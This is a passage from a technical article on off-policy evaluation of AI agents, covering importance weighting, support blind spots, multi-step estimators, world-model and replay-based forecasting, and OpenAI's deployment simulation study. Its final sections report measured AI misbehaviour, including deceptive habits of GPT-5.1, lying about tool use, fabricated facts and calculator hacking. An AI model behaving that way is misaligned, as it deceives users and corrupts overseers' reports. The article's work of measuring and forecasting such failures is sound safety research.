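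In the refund log, the weights sum to about 100,000 and their squares to about 1,081,000, so the effective sample size is about 9,250. For estimating harm, though, the log is only as informative as about 1,000 sessions of the candidate. If the shop had watched the candidate for 9,250 sessions, it would expect to see 46 harms, and its standard error would be 0.07%. The weighted log contains five harms and has a standard error three times as large.

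The effective sample size formula goes wrong because it uses the weights but not the outcomes. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace it to a definition that compares two variances. Those variances depend on the quantity being estimated, but the approximations used to derive the formula remove that dependence. They warn that the same weighted sample can estimate one quantity well and be disastrous for another, and give rare events as an example. The formula also ignores where the samples lie, a problem that Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, take up for methods that sample from several distributions at once. A developer who reports a weighted harm rate should therefore also report how many harmful sessions it is based on and the weight of each.

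### When the old agent always checked

Now suppose the deployed agent never skips the identity check. All 100,000 logged refunds follow a check, none causes harm, and every session has weight $0.9/1=0.9$. The inverse propensity estimate of the candidate's harm rate and its standard error are both exactly 0%. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full 100,000. But the candidate would pay without a check in 10% of sessions, and the log contains no information about what happens then.

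To find what the log does establish, let $U(x)$ be the set of actions that the deployed agent never takes in situation $x$, and split the candidate's harm rate in two:

$$
V(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\notin U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big]}_{V_{\text{seen}}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big]}_{V_{\text{unseen}}}
$$

The log can estimate $V_{\text{seen}}$. As with the refunds that the fraud filter blocked, the harm rates in the other part could be anything from 0 to 1, so

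$$
V_{\text{seen}}\;\le\;V(\pi)\;\le\;V_{\text{seen}}+D,\qquad D=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\Big]
$$

Here $V_{\text{seen}}=0$ and $D=0.1$, so the candidate's harm rate could be anything from 0% to 10%. Over the next 100,000 sessions, that means between 0 and 10,000 harmful refunds. More logging doesn't narrow the range, because the logs would be identical whether every unchecked refund went to a thief or none did.

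A log's support blind spot for a given candidate is the set of pairs $(x,a)$ that can arise under the candidate but could not have arisen when the log was recorded. Its size, $D$, is the share of the candidate's decisions that fall inside it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call $D$ the support divergence. The blind spot depends on the candidate as well as the log. For example, the same log has no blind spot for a candidate that always checks.

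The inverse propensity estimator treats everything in the blind spot as having an outcome of 0. The shop records harm as 1, so it gets the most optimistic answer, 0% harm. If it recorded a safe session as 1 instead, the same formula would estimate that 90% of sessions are safe, which implies 10% harm. The two ends of the range therefore come from applying the same estimator to the same facts, coded differently. Sachdeva and colleagues saw this effect in tests when they shifted rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, which badly hurt the policies they trained with this estimator.

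Self-normalising instead implicitly assumes that the missing sessions resemble the others. Suppose refunds after a check caused harm 1% of the time and refunds without one 5% of the time. The candidate's true rate would be 1.4%, but inverse propensity weighting would give 0.9% and self-normalising 1.0%. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that using the self-normalised score to search for a policy can even favour policies that take actions outside the logged range, because the sum of weights in the denominator shrinks.

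### Checking for a blind spot

Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected value of the average weight and the size of the blind spot always sum to 1, which makes the average weight a useful check. In the log without unchecked refunds, the average weight is 0.9, so a tenth of the candidate's behaviour is missing. An analyst who self-normalises should look at the average weight first, because self-normalising rescales the weights so that they always average 1.

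The check detects large gaps but can miss small ones. In the original refund log, chance moves the average weight by about 0.01. If the candidate also took some action in one of every 10,000 sessions, and the deployed agent never took it, the average would fall by only 0.0001. That action could raise the harm rate by as much as 0.01 percentage points, which is twice the deployed agent's total harm rate.

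Bottou and colleagues build the bound into their estimates by dropping every session whose weight reaches a cutoff $R$, estimating from the rest, and adding a margin for whatever the remaining weights don't cover. This gives two kinds of uncertainty. Logging for longer reduces the kind that comes from a small sample, but if the deployed system explored too little, the developer has to change what it does while logging.

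The original refund log has only the sampling problem, and the log of the agent that always checks has only the exploration problem. The cutoff has to be chosen carefully. Bottou and colleagues set theirs at the fifth-largest weight in the data. In the original refund log, 100 sessions tie for the largest weight, so this rule would drop all of them, including the shop's five harms, and produce a range of 0% to 10%.

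A tiny propensity is almost as bad as a propensity of zero. Suppose the deployed agent skips the check once in a million sessions, so the weight rises to 100,000. Support holds and the estimator is unbiased. But about 199 out of 200 logs would contain no harmful refund and give an estimate of 0%. The remaining log would usually contain one and give an estimate of 100%. The average over many logs is the correct 0.5%, but a shop with only one log can't take that average.

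According to *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026), Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that accurate estimation takes roughly $e^{K}$ samples. For a harm rate, $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the candidate's harmful sessions and all of the deployed agent's sessions, which measures how much the two distributions differ. In the original refund example, $e^{K}$ is 20,000, the average number of sessions per harm for the deployed agent. With a propensity of one in a million, $e^{K}$ is 20 million.

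The estimated standard error won't show that a log is too short. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that a test based on the estimated variance will probably be passed by some sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however different the two distributions are. In the one-in-a-million case, the estimated standard error is zero if the log contains no harmful refunds.

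### Remedies and what they assume

Sachdeva and colleagues study three responses to missing support. They aim to learn a good new policy from a log, a task that tolerates more error than judging whether a particular agent is safe.

The developer can restrict the new agent by setting the probability of any action the old agent would never have taken in that situation to zero and rescaling the others. The refund candidate would then always check, and the log is good evidence about an agent that always checks. This holds only if the restriction stays in place after release, for example because the refund tool blocks payments without a check. In general, the running system has to work out what the old agent might have done in each new situation, which can take a lot of computation. The approach also did poorly in the tests on image classification and credit-card fraud data. Sachdeva and colleagues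 suspect that it often removes the best action.

An evaluator can fill in the missing outcomes in two ways. The conservative way is to assign the worst possible outcome to every unsupported action. This requires no assumption beyond the range of possible outcomes, and for the refund candidate it gives 10%, the upper bound. The other way is to predict the outcomes with a model, but the estimate is then biased by the model's average error on actions for which it has no data. A model fitted only to refunds that followed a check could easily predict no harm for refunds made without one.

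The doubly robust estimator has the same weakness, because the blind spot contains no logged outcomes that could correct the model. It was among the best methods when the model was good, but it performed substantially worse when Sachdeva and colleagues hid some of the model's inputs.

The developer can **restrict the candidates** to policies whose blind spot is no larger than some limit $\kappa$, using the average weight to estimate its size. This method needs no outcome model, and Sachdeva and colleagues recommend it for practical use. It assumes the developer can tolerate an error of up to $\kappa$ times the range of outcomes. A limit of 1% may be fine for movie recommendations. To keep the hidden harm below the deployed agent's 0.005%, the shop would need a limit of 1 in 20,000, which is far too small to estimate from the average weight in a log of this size.

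A developer can also keep the candidate and accept a range instead of a single estimate. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the range by assuming that average outcomes change gradually between similar situations. Suppose the deployed agent skips checks only on refunds up to \$50, and 5% of unchecked refunds at \$50 are harmful. If that rate changes by at most one percentage point for every \$10, then at \$100 it lies between 0% and 10%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

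The developer has to choose the rate of change, and Khan and colleagues suggest trying several rates to see how the conclusion changes. Fraud could easily break the assumption, since thieves may concentrate at the amounts where the payouts become worthwhile. If the deployed agent never skips the check at any amount, the developer has no data to extrapolate from.

Other methods replace the candidate with a policy that stays within the log's support. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that this changes the original question.

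### What counts as the same action

The refund agent has two actions, but a language model chooses among an enormous number of possible texts. Two models that both run the check will word their messages differently, so the exact text from one may be very improbable under the other. *OTROPE* reports that small differences in the probability of each word accumulate over a long response, leaving most weights near zero and a few very large. The weighted correction in the doubly robust estimator then nearly vanishes. Outside users of a commercial model often can't get the word probabilities needed to compute the weights.

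One solution is to compute the weights from a coarser description of the action. At Bing, users saw the ads but not the scores behind them, so Bottou and colleagues could use the probability of the displayed set of ads instead of that of the exact scores. Many scores lead to the same set of ads, so this extended the range of thresholds for which their estimates were accurate. The method is valid only if the scores affect the outcome through that set alone. It worked for clicks but not for revenue, because the scores also affected prices. Similarly, the shop can group responses by whether the agent ran the check, if nothing else in a response affects who gets the money.

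OTROPE converts responses into numerical vectors that represent their meaning and gives more weight to old responses that resemble the candidate's, so it doesn't need action probabilities. It uses human grades of the old responses to correct an AI grader's scores of the new ones. In one test, which estimated how often people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of other models, its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.41 for plain importance weighting.

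The method still needs support, which here means that the old agent must have had some chance of giving a response similar in meaning to any the new agent might give. It also assumes that responses with similar meanings have similar grading errors. That assumption is more plausible for chat answers than for tool calls, where a refund of \$38 and one of \$3,800 look much alike.

### Requests the log lacks

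The same algebra corrects for a change in the requests, which statisticians call covariate shift. If the log's requests follow $P_{\text{log}}(x)$ and next month's will follow $P_{\text{next}}(x)$, the weight gains a second ratio:

$$
w=\frac{P_{\text{next}}(x)}{P_{\text{log}}(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}
$$

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 logged requests came from customers locked out of their email accounts, the deployed agent handled 10 of them harmfully, and there was no other harm. The logged harm rate is 0.01%. If such customers will make up 1% of requests next month instead of 0.1%, each of their sessions gets a weight of 10, and the forecast for the same agent is $10\times10/100{,}000=0.1\%$. The forecast again depends on 10 harmful sessions, however many others are in the log. If the shop also changes agents, the two ratios multiply, so an action that the candidate takes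 100 times as often as the deployed agent would have a weight of 1,000 in these sessions.

Now suppose the shop starts selling gift cards, and 2% of next month's requests will concern them. The log contains no such requests, so $P_{\text{log}}(x)=0$ and there is no session to weight. The average weight falls to 0.98, and the upper bound on harm rises by two percentage points, even if the agent hasn't changed. The blind spot now includes every situation that can arise next month but could not have arisen during logging, whatever the agent does in it.

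Reweighting requests also assumes that the same request and action lead to harm as often as before. The data leak in the earlier example would break this assumption, because impostors' messages can look just like those from real customers. Unless the log records something that distinguishes the two groups, the weights stay at 1 and the forecast stays too low.

The shop can hide either kind of blind spot from its calculations by using broader categories. If it files gift-card refunds under "refunds", the log appears to have full support and the average weight returns to 1. But the shop is then assuming that gift-card refunds are as safe as the refunds it has already seen, even though a thief can spend a gift card within minutes.

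## Off-policy estimators for runs of many steps

The refund agent made one choice that mattered, but many agents make dozens before anyone learns how the task went. Suppose the shop also uses its agent for warranty disputes, where it searches old emails, asks for photos and files claims with the courier. A typical session takes fifty steps, so its importance weight is a product of fifty ratios, one per step, and small differences between the two agents compound.

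### Fifty ratios multiplied

Write $w_{1:t}$ for the weight of a session's first $t$ steps:

$$
w_{1:t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}{\pi_0(a_k\mid h_k)}
$$

The simplest estimator multiplies each session's outcome by its full weight $w_{1:T}$ and averages over the log. It is unbiased if the conditions from the single-step case hold at every step.

A deterministic candidate always does the same thing after the same history. If the deployed agent did anything else at any step, the ratio for that step is zero, so the whole session gets zero weight. If the deployed agent picks the candidate's action with probability 0.9 at each of 50 steps, the share of sessions that match throughout is $0.9^{50}$, or about 515 in 100,000. With a probability of 0.8, only one or two in 100,000 match. Each matching session is weighted by the inverse of the share that match, to make up for the sessions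 with zero weight.

The table assumes that the candidate's true harm rate is 0.5%.

| Agreement per step | Matching sessions, of 100,000 | Weight of each | Standard error of the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60,500 | 1.7 | 0.03% |
| 95% | 7,694 | 13 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 515 | 194 | 0.31% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 70,065 | 5.9% |

At 80% agreement, more than 99 logs in 100 would contain no harmful matching session and would give an estimate of 0%. Most of the others would give 70%. Self-normalising doesn't fix this, because about a quarter of logs would contain no matching session, and the estimate would then be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

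Two competent agents can easily disagree this often. For example, one may open the newest email first and the other the oldest. In the product, this harmless difference removes the session just as a skipped identity check does.

### Ending the weight at the harm

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, observed that the weight on an outcome shouldn't depend on choices made after it. Their per-decision estimator therefore splits a session's result into outcomes $y_t$ that occur at particular steps, and weights each one only by the choices up to that point:

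$$
\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_{i,1:t}\;y_{i,t}
$$

Suppose the harm in a warranty dispute is a payment to the wrong person, and the agent always pays at step 10. Even at 80% agreement per step, about 10,700 sessions match for the first ten steps. Each has a weight of 9.3, and the standard error falls from 5.9% to 0.07%. But the weight can stop at step 10 only if the shop can identify the step at which the harm occurs and nothing later can undo it. If the agent can still cancel the payment at step 40, the weight has to include every step up to 40. If a grader gives one verdict on the whole session, the verdict can't be tied to a particular step, so the weight has to cover the whole session.

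The method assumes that the evaluator knows the deployed agent's action probabilities, that these depend only on the current state, and that every action has a nonzero probability in every state. Precup and colleagues also proposed tree backup, which needs none of these assumptions. But it requires every combination of state and action to keep recurring in the log, which practically never happens when the state is a long transcript.

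Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust estimator to many steps. Let $\hat q(h_t,a_t)$ be a model's prediction of the harm still to come after action $a_t$, let $\hat v(h_t)$ be the average of those predictions over the candidate's possible actions, and let $\rho_t$ be the ratio for step $t$ alone. The estimator starts at the end of a session, with $\hat V_{T+1}=0$, and works backwards:

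$$
\hat V_t=\hat v(h_t)+\rho_t\big(y_t+\hat V_{t+1}-\hat q(h_t,a_t)\big)
$$

At each step, the estimator takes the model's prediction and adds the weighted difference between what followed and the prediction. The estimate is the average over the log of $\hat V_1$, the corrected prediction at the first step. It is unbiased if the propensities are correct and the model was fitted on separate data. Good predictions make the differences smaller, so the weights have less to magnify. On a standard 100-step simulation of a car climbing out of a valley, this estimator usually beat plain and self-normalised weighting.

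Jiang and Li also proved a limit on what any such method can do. When every history counts as a state of its own and the outcome arrives at the end, no unbiased estimator can have a variance per session below

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[w_{1:t-1}^2\;\mathrm{Var}\big(V(h_t)\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1}\big)\Big]
$$

Here $V(h_t)$ is the candidate's true expected outcome from history $h_t$. The variance inside the brackets comes from chance in the environment, and the squared weight multiplies it. In the warranty example, suppose the shop learns who was lying only after the last step, and the chance of harm is 0.5% however the matching session went. Then a perfect prediction model would reduce the standard errors in the table by less than 1%. The other way to reduce the variance is to assume something about how histories relate to one another.

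### Treating different histories as the same state

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, gave the exponential growth of the weights its usual name, the curse of horizon, and proposed weighting the states an agent visits instead of its whole runs. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the candidate spends in state $s$, and $d_{\pi_0}(s)$ the same for the deployed agent, the weight of one logged step is

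$$
\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi_0}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}
$$

The paper's example is a ring of states on which an agent can step clockwise or counterclockwise. Suppose the deployed agent steps clockwise 80% of the time and the candidate steps counterclockwise 80% of the time. The average squared weight is 3.25 for one step and about $4\times10^{25}$ for fifty steps. But each agent divides its time equally among the states, so the ratio of their state frequencies is always 1 and the estimator needs only the single-step weight.

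In general, the evaluator has to estimate the state ratio. Liu, Tang and colleagues do this with a balance condition: the previous state's ratio times the action ratio, averaged over all the logged steps that led into a given state, must equal that state's ratio. They fit the state ratios to meet this condition, using a second function to find where it fails. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds a value estimate, so the result can be accurate if either the state ratios or the value estimate is accurate.

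The method assumes known action ratios, a log that covers every state, and states that contain everything relevant to what happens next. An agent's whole transcript meets the last requirement, but its state ratio is exactly $w_{1:t-1}$, the product the method was meant to avoid. To benefit from the method, the shop has to replace the transcript with a summary, such as the amount claimed, whether a photo arrived and whether the agent checked the customer's identity. Suppose one customer also asked at step 3 to receive the money in a new bank account. The summary puts that session in the same state as an ordinary one, although fraud is much more likely in it.

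### Predicting the outcome without weights

Fitted Q evaluation drops the product altogether. It trains a function to satisfy

$$
\hat q(s_t,a_t)\approx y_t+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_{t+1})\,\hat q(s_{t+1},a)
$$

so that the predicted harm after an action equals the harm at that step plus what the candidate should expect from the next state. The evaluator then reads off the prediction for the start of a session.

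A learned world model instead imitates the environment. The evaluator trains it on logged tool results and customer replies, lets the candidate act inside it, and tallies the outcomes of the simulated sessions. Both approaches avoid exploding weights, and both assume the log is informative about the actions the candidate prefers. A world model's mistakes also affect later steps, since the candidate responds to what the model generates. Jiang and Li warn that the bias of a fitted model is generally hard to quantify from the data.

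### Difficulties that come with text

These estimators mostly grew up on problems with short lists of actions and known probabilities. A language agent writes its actions as text, and software converts the text into something the environment accepts. The true propensity of an action is therefore the total probability of every string that the software would convert into it:

$$
\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_u \tilde\pi(u\mid h)\;\Gamma(a\mid h,u)
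$$

Here $\tilde\pi(u\mid h)$ is the model's probability of writing the string $u$, and $\Gamma$ is the conversion rule. Nobody can list all those strings, so evaluators usually score one standard wording and assume it is close enough.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues found a case where the logged action differed from the one the agent wrote. An agent in a simulated house wrote "go to garbagecan 1." with a full stop. It was already standing there, so the environment didn't offer that command. The software looked for the permitted command that shared the most words with the agent's text, broke a tie by list order, and sent the agent to cabinet 1. The log records the trip to the cabinet, but the model's probability of writing "go to cabinet 1" is a poor estimate of the probability of that trip.

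Developers often run agents at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely next token. The logged action then has a true propensity of 1 and every alternative has 0, whatever probabilities the model assigns to them, so support fails the first time the candidate would do something else. Providers of closed models may also withhold the model's probabilities, and a log may mix several versions and prompts without recording which one was running.

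### ADWM on four benchmarks

Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested how much this matters in a 2026 study. Their method, ADWM (Autoregressive Diffusion World Model), compresses each observation into 64 numbers. A diffusion model generates the next observation in that compressed form by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. An adapter turns the numbers into input the candidate can read, the candidate acts, and the cycle repeats. Another component predicts the reward.

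The experiments used four benchmarks, HotpotQA (questions that draw on several documents), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments), ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and WebShop (online purchases). Each world model was trained on 256 to 744 runs by other agents, of which 3.5% to 12.5% succeeded. The candidates were published models that had produced none of those runs.

The researchers created candidates of different quality by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a model's actions with random permitted ones. They ran each candidate in the real benchmark, usually for 64 to 128 episodes, and compared the true ranking with each estimator's. A rank correlation of +1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed.

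When half the actions were random, the likelihood ratios of whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. One doubly robust estimate had an absolute value of about $6\times10^{20}$.

| Estimator | Mean rank correlation | Lowest of six comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | +0.82 | +0.67 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
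| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Plain importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The second row overstates how well self-normalising works. Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute its positive results to ties, which arose when weights became too small for the computer to represent. The fitted Q baseline was also at a disadvantage because it lacked the candidate's full action probabilities. It assumed instead that the candidate always takes the action with the highest predicted value, so it was hardly evaluating that particular candidate.

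ADWM was the only method with a positive correlation in all six comparisons, but five comparisons ranked just five points each. A random ordering of five points scores +0.9 or better about 4% of the time. The 95% interval for one ALFWorld comparison runs from −0.91 to +1.00. In the other ALFWorld comparison, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to +1.00 across five random seeds, and the headline figure of +0.80 comes from averaging the estimates before ranking them. The sixth comparison pooled two models to get ten points and found a correlation of +0.81, with an interval from +0.23 to +1.00.

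The test is also easier than it looks, because candidates that act more randomly nearly always do worse. The original version of fitted Q evaluation used a formula that made its estimates fall linearly as randomness rose, so it scored about +0.9 everywhere, even when its underlying predictions were wrong. The researchers noticed and corrected this, but the error shows that an estimator can score well on this test by tracking randomness, even if it can't tell two competent agents apart.

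ADWM's absolute estimates were far off. In the first ALFWorld comparison, true success fell from 15.3% to zero as randomness rose, while the estimates stayed between 53.7% and 55.4%. Two mixtures that never succeeded in 72 real episodes got estimates of about 54%. Training repeated each successful run five times to balance the data, which may have contributed to the error. A developer couldn't have caught the problem from the training curves, because the model's held-out losses showed no consistent relation to the accuracy of its estimates.

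ADWM's steering also seems likely to distort rates, because it favours simulated observations that make the candidate's later actions more probable. An environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent took it, so a perfect world model would need no steering. Suppose 5% of identity checks fail. After a pass, both agents always pay. After a failure, each agent either refuses or asks for another document, and the candidate is equally likely to do either. With every steering strength set to 1, the paper's formula halves the weight of failed checks relative to passed ones, so their share drops from 5% to 2.6%. A proof in the appendix is meant to show that steering recovers the candidate's true distribution if the model of the logged runs is perfect, but it drops the deployed agent's action probabilities from an integral.

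Steering did help with ranking. Without it, the WebShop correlation fell from +0.90 to +0.30. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest using ADWM to rank candidates offline, then testing the best candidates, or those hardest to tell apart, in a small number of real runs. That is reasonable, because ADWM ranks candidates better than it estimates their scores.

### Matching by meaning

Another way to avoid likelihoods is to match responses by meaning, as *OTROPE*, published in September 2026, does. Its estimate adds two terms:

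$$
\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(g_i-\hat g(z_i)\big)
$$

The first term is the AI grader's average score $\hat g$ on the candidate's $N$ responses. The second is the grader's weighted average error on the $n$ old responses, whose human grades are $g_i$. The weights come from optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. Without the smoothing that speeds up the calculation, this amounts to nearest-neighbour matching. If an old response is the closest match for 30 of 1,000 candidate responses, its weight is 3%.

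A nearest neighbour always exists, however far away it is, and the weights sum to 1 by construction. The average-weight check therefore can't detect a support blind spot here, and an evaluator should look at the matching distances instead. The method can also need many graded responses. One term in the proven error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is roughly the number of dimensions in which responses vary. If $d_0$ were 10, halving that term would take 1,024 times as many graded responses.

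OTROPE handles single exchanges and leaves conversations to future work. Extending it to conversations is not trivial because the method needs fresh output from the candidate. It is easy to run the candidate on old prompts, but a fifty-step session also requires customers and tools that respond to it.

### A health coach with seven users

In a smaller study, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) collected 280 rated turns from seven students' conversations with a health coach that could run code, search the web and send emails. They reduced the action in each turn to which tool the coach used, if any, and whether its style was concise or detailed.

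The system hadn't recorded its propensities, so they trained classifiers to predict the coach's choices and used the predicted probabilities instead. They capped the weights at 50. The average calibration error for the tool choice was about 16 percentage points. If the true propensity is 20%, an error of that size changes the weight from 5 to about 3 or about 23. The cap affected at most 0.29% of the weights, but the others could still be wrong.

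A policy of always using a tool got the best combined score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), against 0.044 for never using one. On the two components that Ozolcer and Bae report separately (tool results with engagement, and user satisfaction), the same policy scored slightly below never using a tool. It scored higher only on the combined measure, which weights the components differently for users with high and low health literacy.

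For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool looked worse on both components. With seven users in four groups, that finding could come from one or two people, but it shows how a good average can hide a group that does badly.

The weights stayed manageable because Ozolcer and Bae evaluated each turn separately, given the conversation so far. They don't claim to estimate long-run value. If constant tool use tires people out by the tenth turn, this method won't capture that effect, because the earlier turns in the log still come from the old coach.

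### From average reward to rare harm

Suppose an estimator ranked agents perfectly by average reward, and the shop had two candidates. One resolves 70% of disputes and causes serious harm in 1 of 100,000, and the other resolves 74% and causes serious harm in 1 of 1,000. The estimator would rank the second one first because its average reward is higher. Subtracting a penalty for harm from the score would change the order only if the penalty for one harmful session were larger than the reward for about 40 resolved disputes.

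The reward may not reflect the failure. In one WebShop run, the task was to buy a purple men's shirt in extra small. The agent bought from a listing that offered neither the colour nor the size, and the environment gave it a score of 0.73. Partial credit is sensible for measuring progress at shopping, but the purchase is a failure for a customer who can't return the shirt.

A ranking can also be correct despite errors that would make a harm estimate useless. Adding 50 percentage points to every candidate's score doesn't change their order. A safety claim requires an estimate of the harm rate itself, often accurate to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

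Success was uncommon in ALFWorld, so its results give some idea of how a learned model performs when an outcome is rare. The first comparison's training log held 256 runs with a success rate of 3.5%, or about nine successes. Trained on that log, ADWM estimated success rates near 54% for agents that never succeeded. If harm occurred in 1 of 20,000 sessions, a log of that size would have about a 1% chance of containing even one example, so the model would almost certainly have no harmful sessions to learn from.

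The estimators are more useful for measuring a common step that precedes the harm. The shop's log contains no wrong payments, but the shop can still estimate how often the candidate would pay without an identity check, provided the deployed agent sometimes did so. If that choice comes early in the session, per-decision weighting needs only the few ratios before it. To turn this estimate into a harm rate, the shop also needs the share of unchecked payments that go to the wrong person, which neither the ranking nor the weights provide.

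## Replaying recorded conversations with a new model

To replay a recorded conversation, an evaluator cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the candidate model write the next response. The part before the cut is called the prefix. Because replay reuses only the situations and not the deployed agent's own actions, it can cover actions that the agent never took, which importance weighting can't.

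Suppose the refund shop runs its candidate on 100,000 prefixes that each end with a customer asking for money, with a dummy in place of the real refund tool. The candidate will skip the identity check in about 10,000 of them. The shop can count these without knowing the deployed agent's propensities, and the count is equally accurate even if the deployed agent always checked. The estimated skip rate of 10% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

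The shop still can't count harmful refunds. A grader can tell from the response that the agent skipped the identity check, but usually can't tell whether the customer was an impostor. Replay works best for failures that are complete once the response is written, such as a false claim to have searched the web.

Write $X$ for the candidate, $Y$ for the deployed model and $D_Y$ for the distribution of prefixes $h$ in the deployed model's log. Let $g_c(h,a)$ be 1 if the grader finds failure $c$ in response $a$, and 0 otherwise. Replay estimates

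$$
r_c(X\to Y)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim D_Y}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim X(\cdot\mid h)}\big[g_c(h,a)\big]
$$

After release, the prefixes will come from $D_X$ instead, and will contain the candidate's own earlier replies and the users' reactions to them. Replay therefore removes the action ratio used in the state-weighting method and assumes that the state ratio is 1. This assumption is reasonable for an opening message, as long as the same kinds of people write in, but by the tenth message the prefix contains nine replies that the candidate might never have written.

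### Deployment simulation at OpenAI

OpenAI calls its version of replay deployment simulation. It developed from production evaluations that the company published in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that work could predict whether failure rates would rise very significantly. It also reported two deceptive habits of GPT-5.1, which were asking for needless confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. The company then piloted the method on GPT-5.4, and Williams and colleagues published the full procedure in June 2026:

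1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the deployed model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate write the next response in an environment that resembles the real product. The simulation stops after this one response, because preliminary experiments with several turns brought no meaningful improvement.
3. Run an automated audit over the new responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
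4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader prompt for each kind, and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts came.

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. Outside developers build their agents on the API, so the main forecasts don't cover those agents. A separate experiment with employees' Codex sessions used another model to imitate the tools.

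### What the study forecast, and when

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. About 700,000 of these came from two weeks of GPT-5.4's deployment in March 2026 and were used to check the study's forecasts. GPT-5 Thinking graded the conversations for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing the result of a tool call. For the conduct failures, the grader also read the private reasoning of the model being graded.

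Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts are a real test, because Williams and colleagues already had the outcomes for the earlier models. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March, six days before the check sample began. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main results use the revised forecasts, which OpenAI did not have when it decided to release the model.

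The revision made at least one forecast less accurate. The GPT-5.4 system card estimated that 99.9534% of the model's responses would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The revised April forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 63.4.

### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding on a release may care most about which failures will become more common. OpenAI usually predicts this with challenging prompts, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with simulation on nine content categories across three successive upgrades. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those (92%) and challenging prompts in seven (54%).

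Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were on extremism. No model produced any extremist content on those prompts, so each result was a tie, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Simulation still looks better, but with so few cases the size of its advantage is uncertain. It also covers the conduct categories, for which OpenAI has no challenging prompts. With those included, it got 84% of the larger changes right.

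The forecast rates also look accurate at first. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 typically means a true rate of about 7 or 15.

These figures are less impressive next to a much simpler forecast, which assumes that every failure rate stays where it was under GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the outcomes of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the simpler forecast, and the median error is about 1.5 for both. GPT-5.4's most common failure was almost 150 times as frequent as its rarest, so any forecast that gets the common and rare failures roughly right will have a high correlation.

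### No overall gain over the last model's rates

Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison as their primary hypothesis, but the data didn't support it. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts.

| Failures per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
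| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

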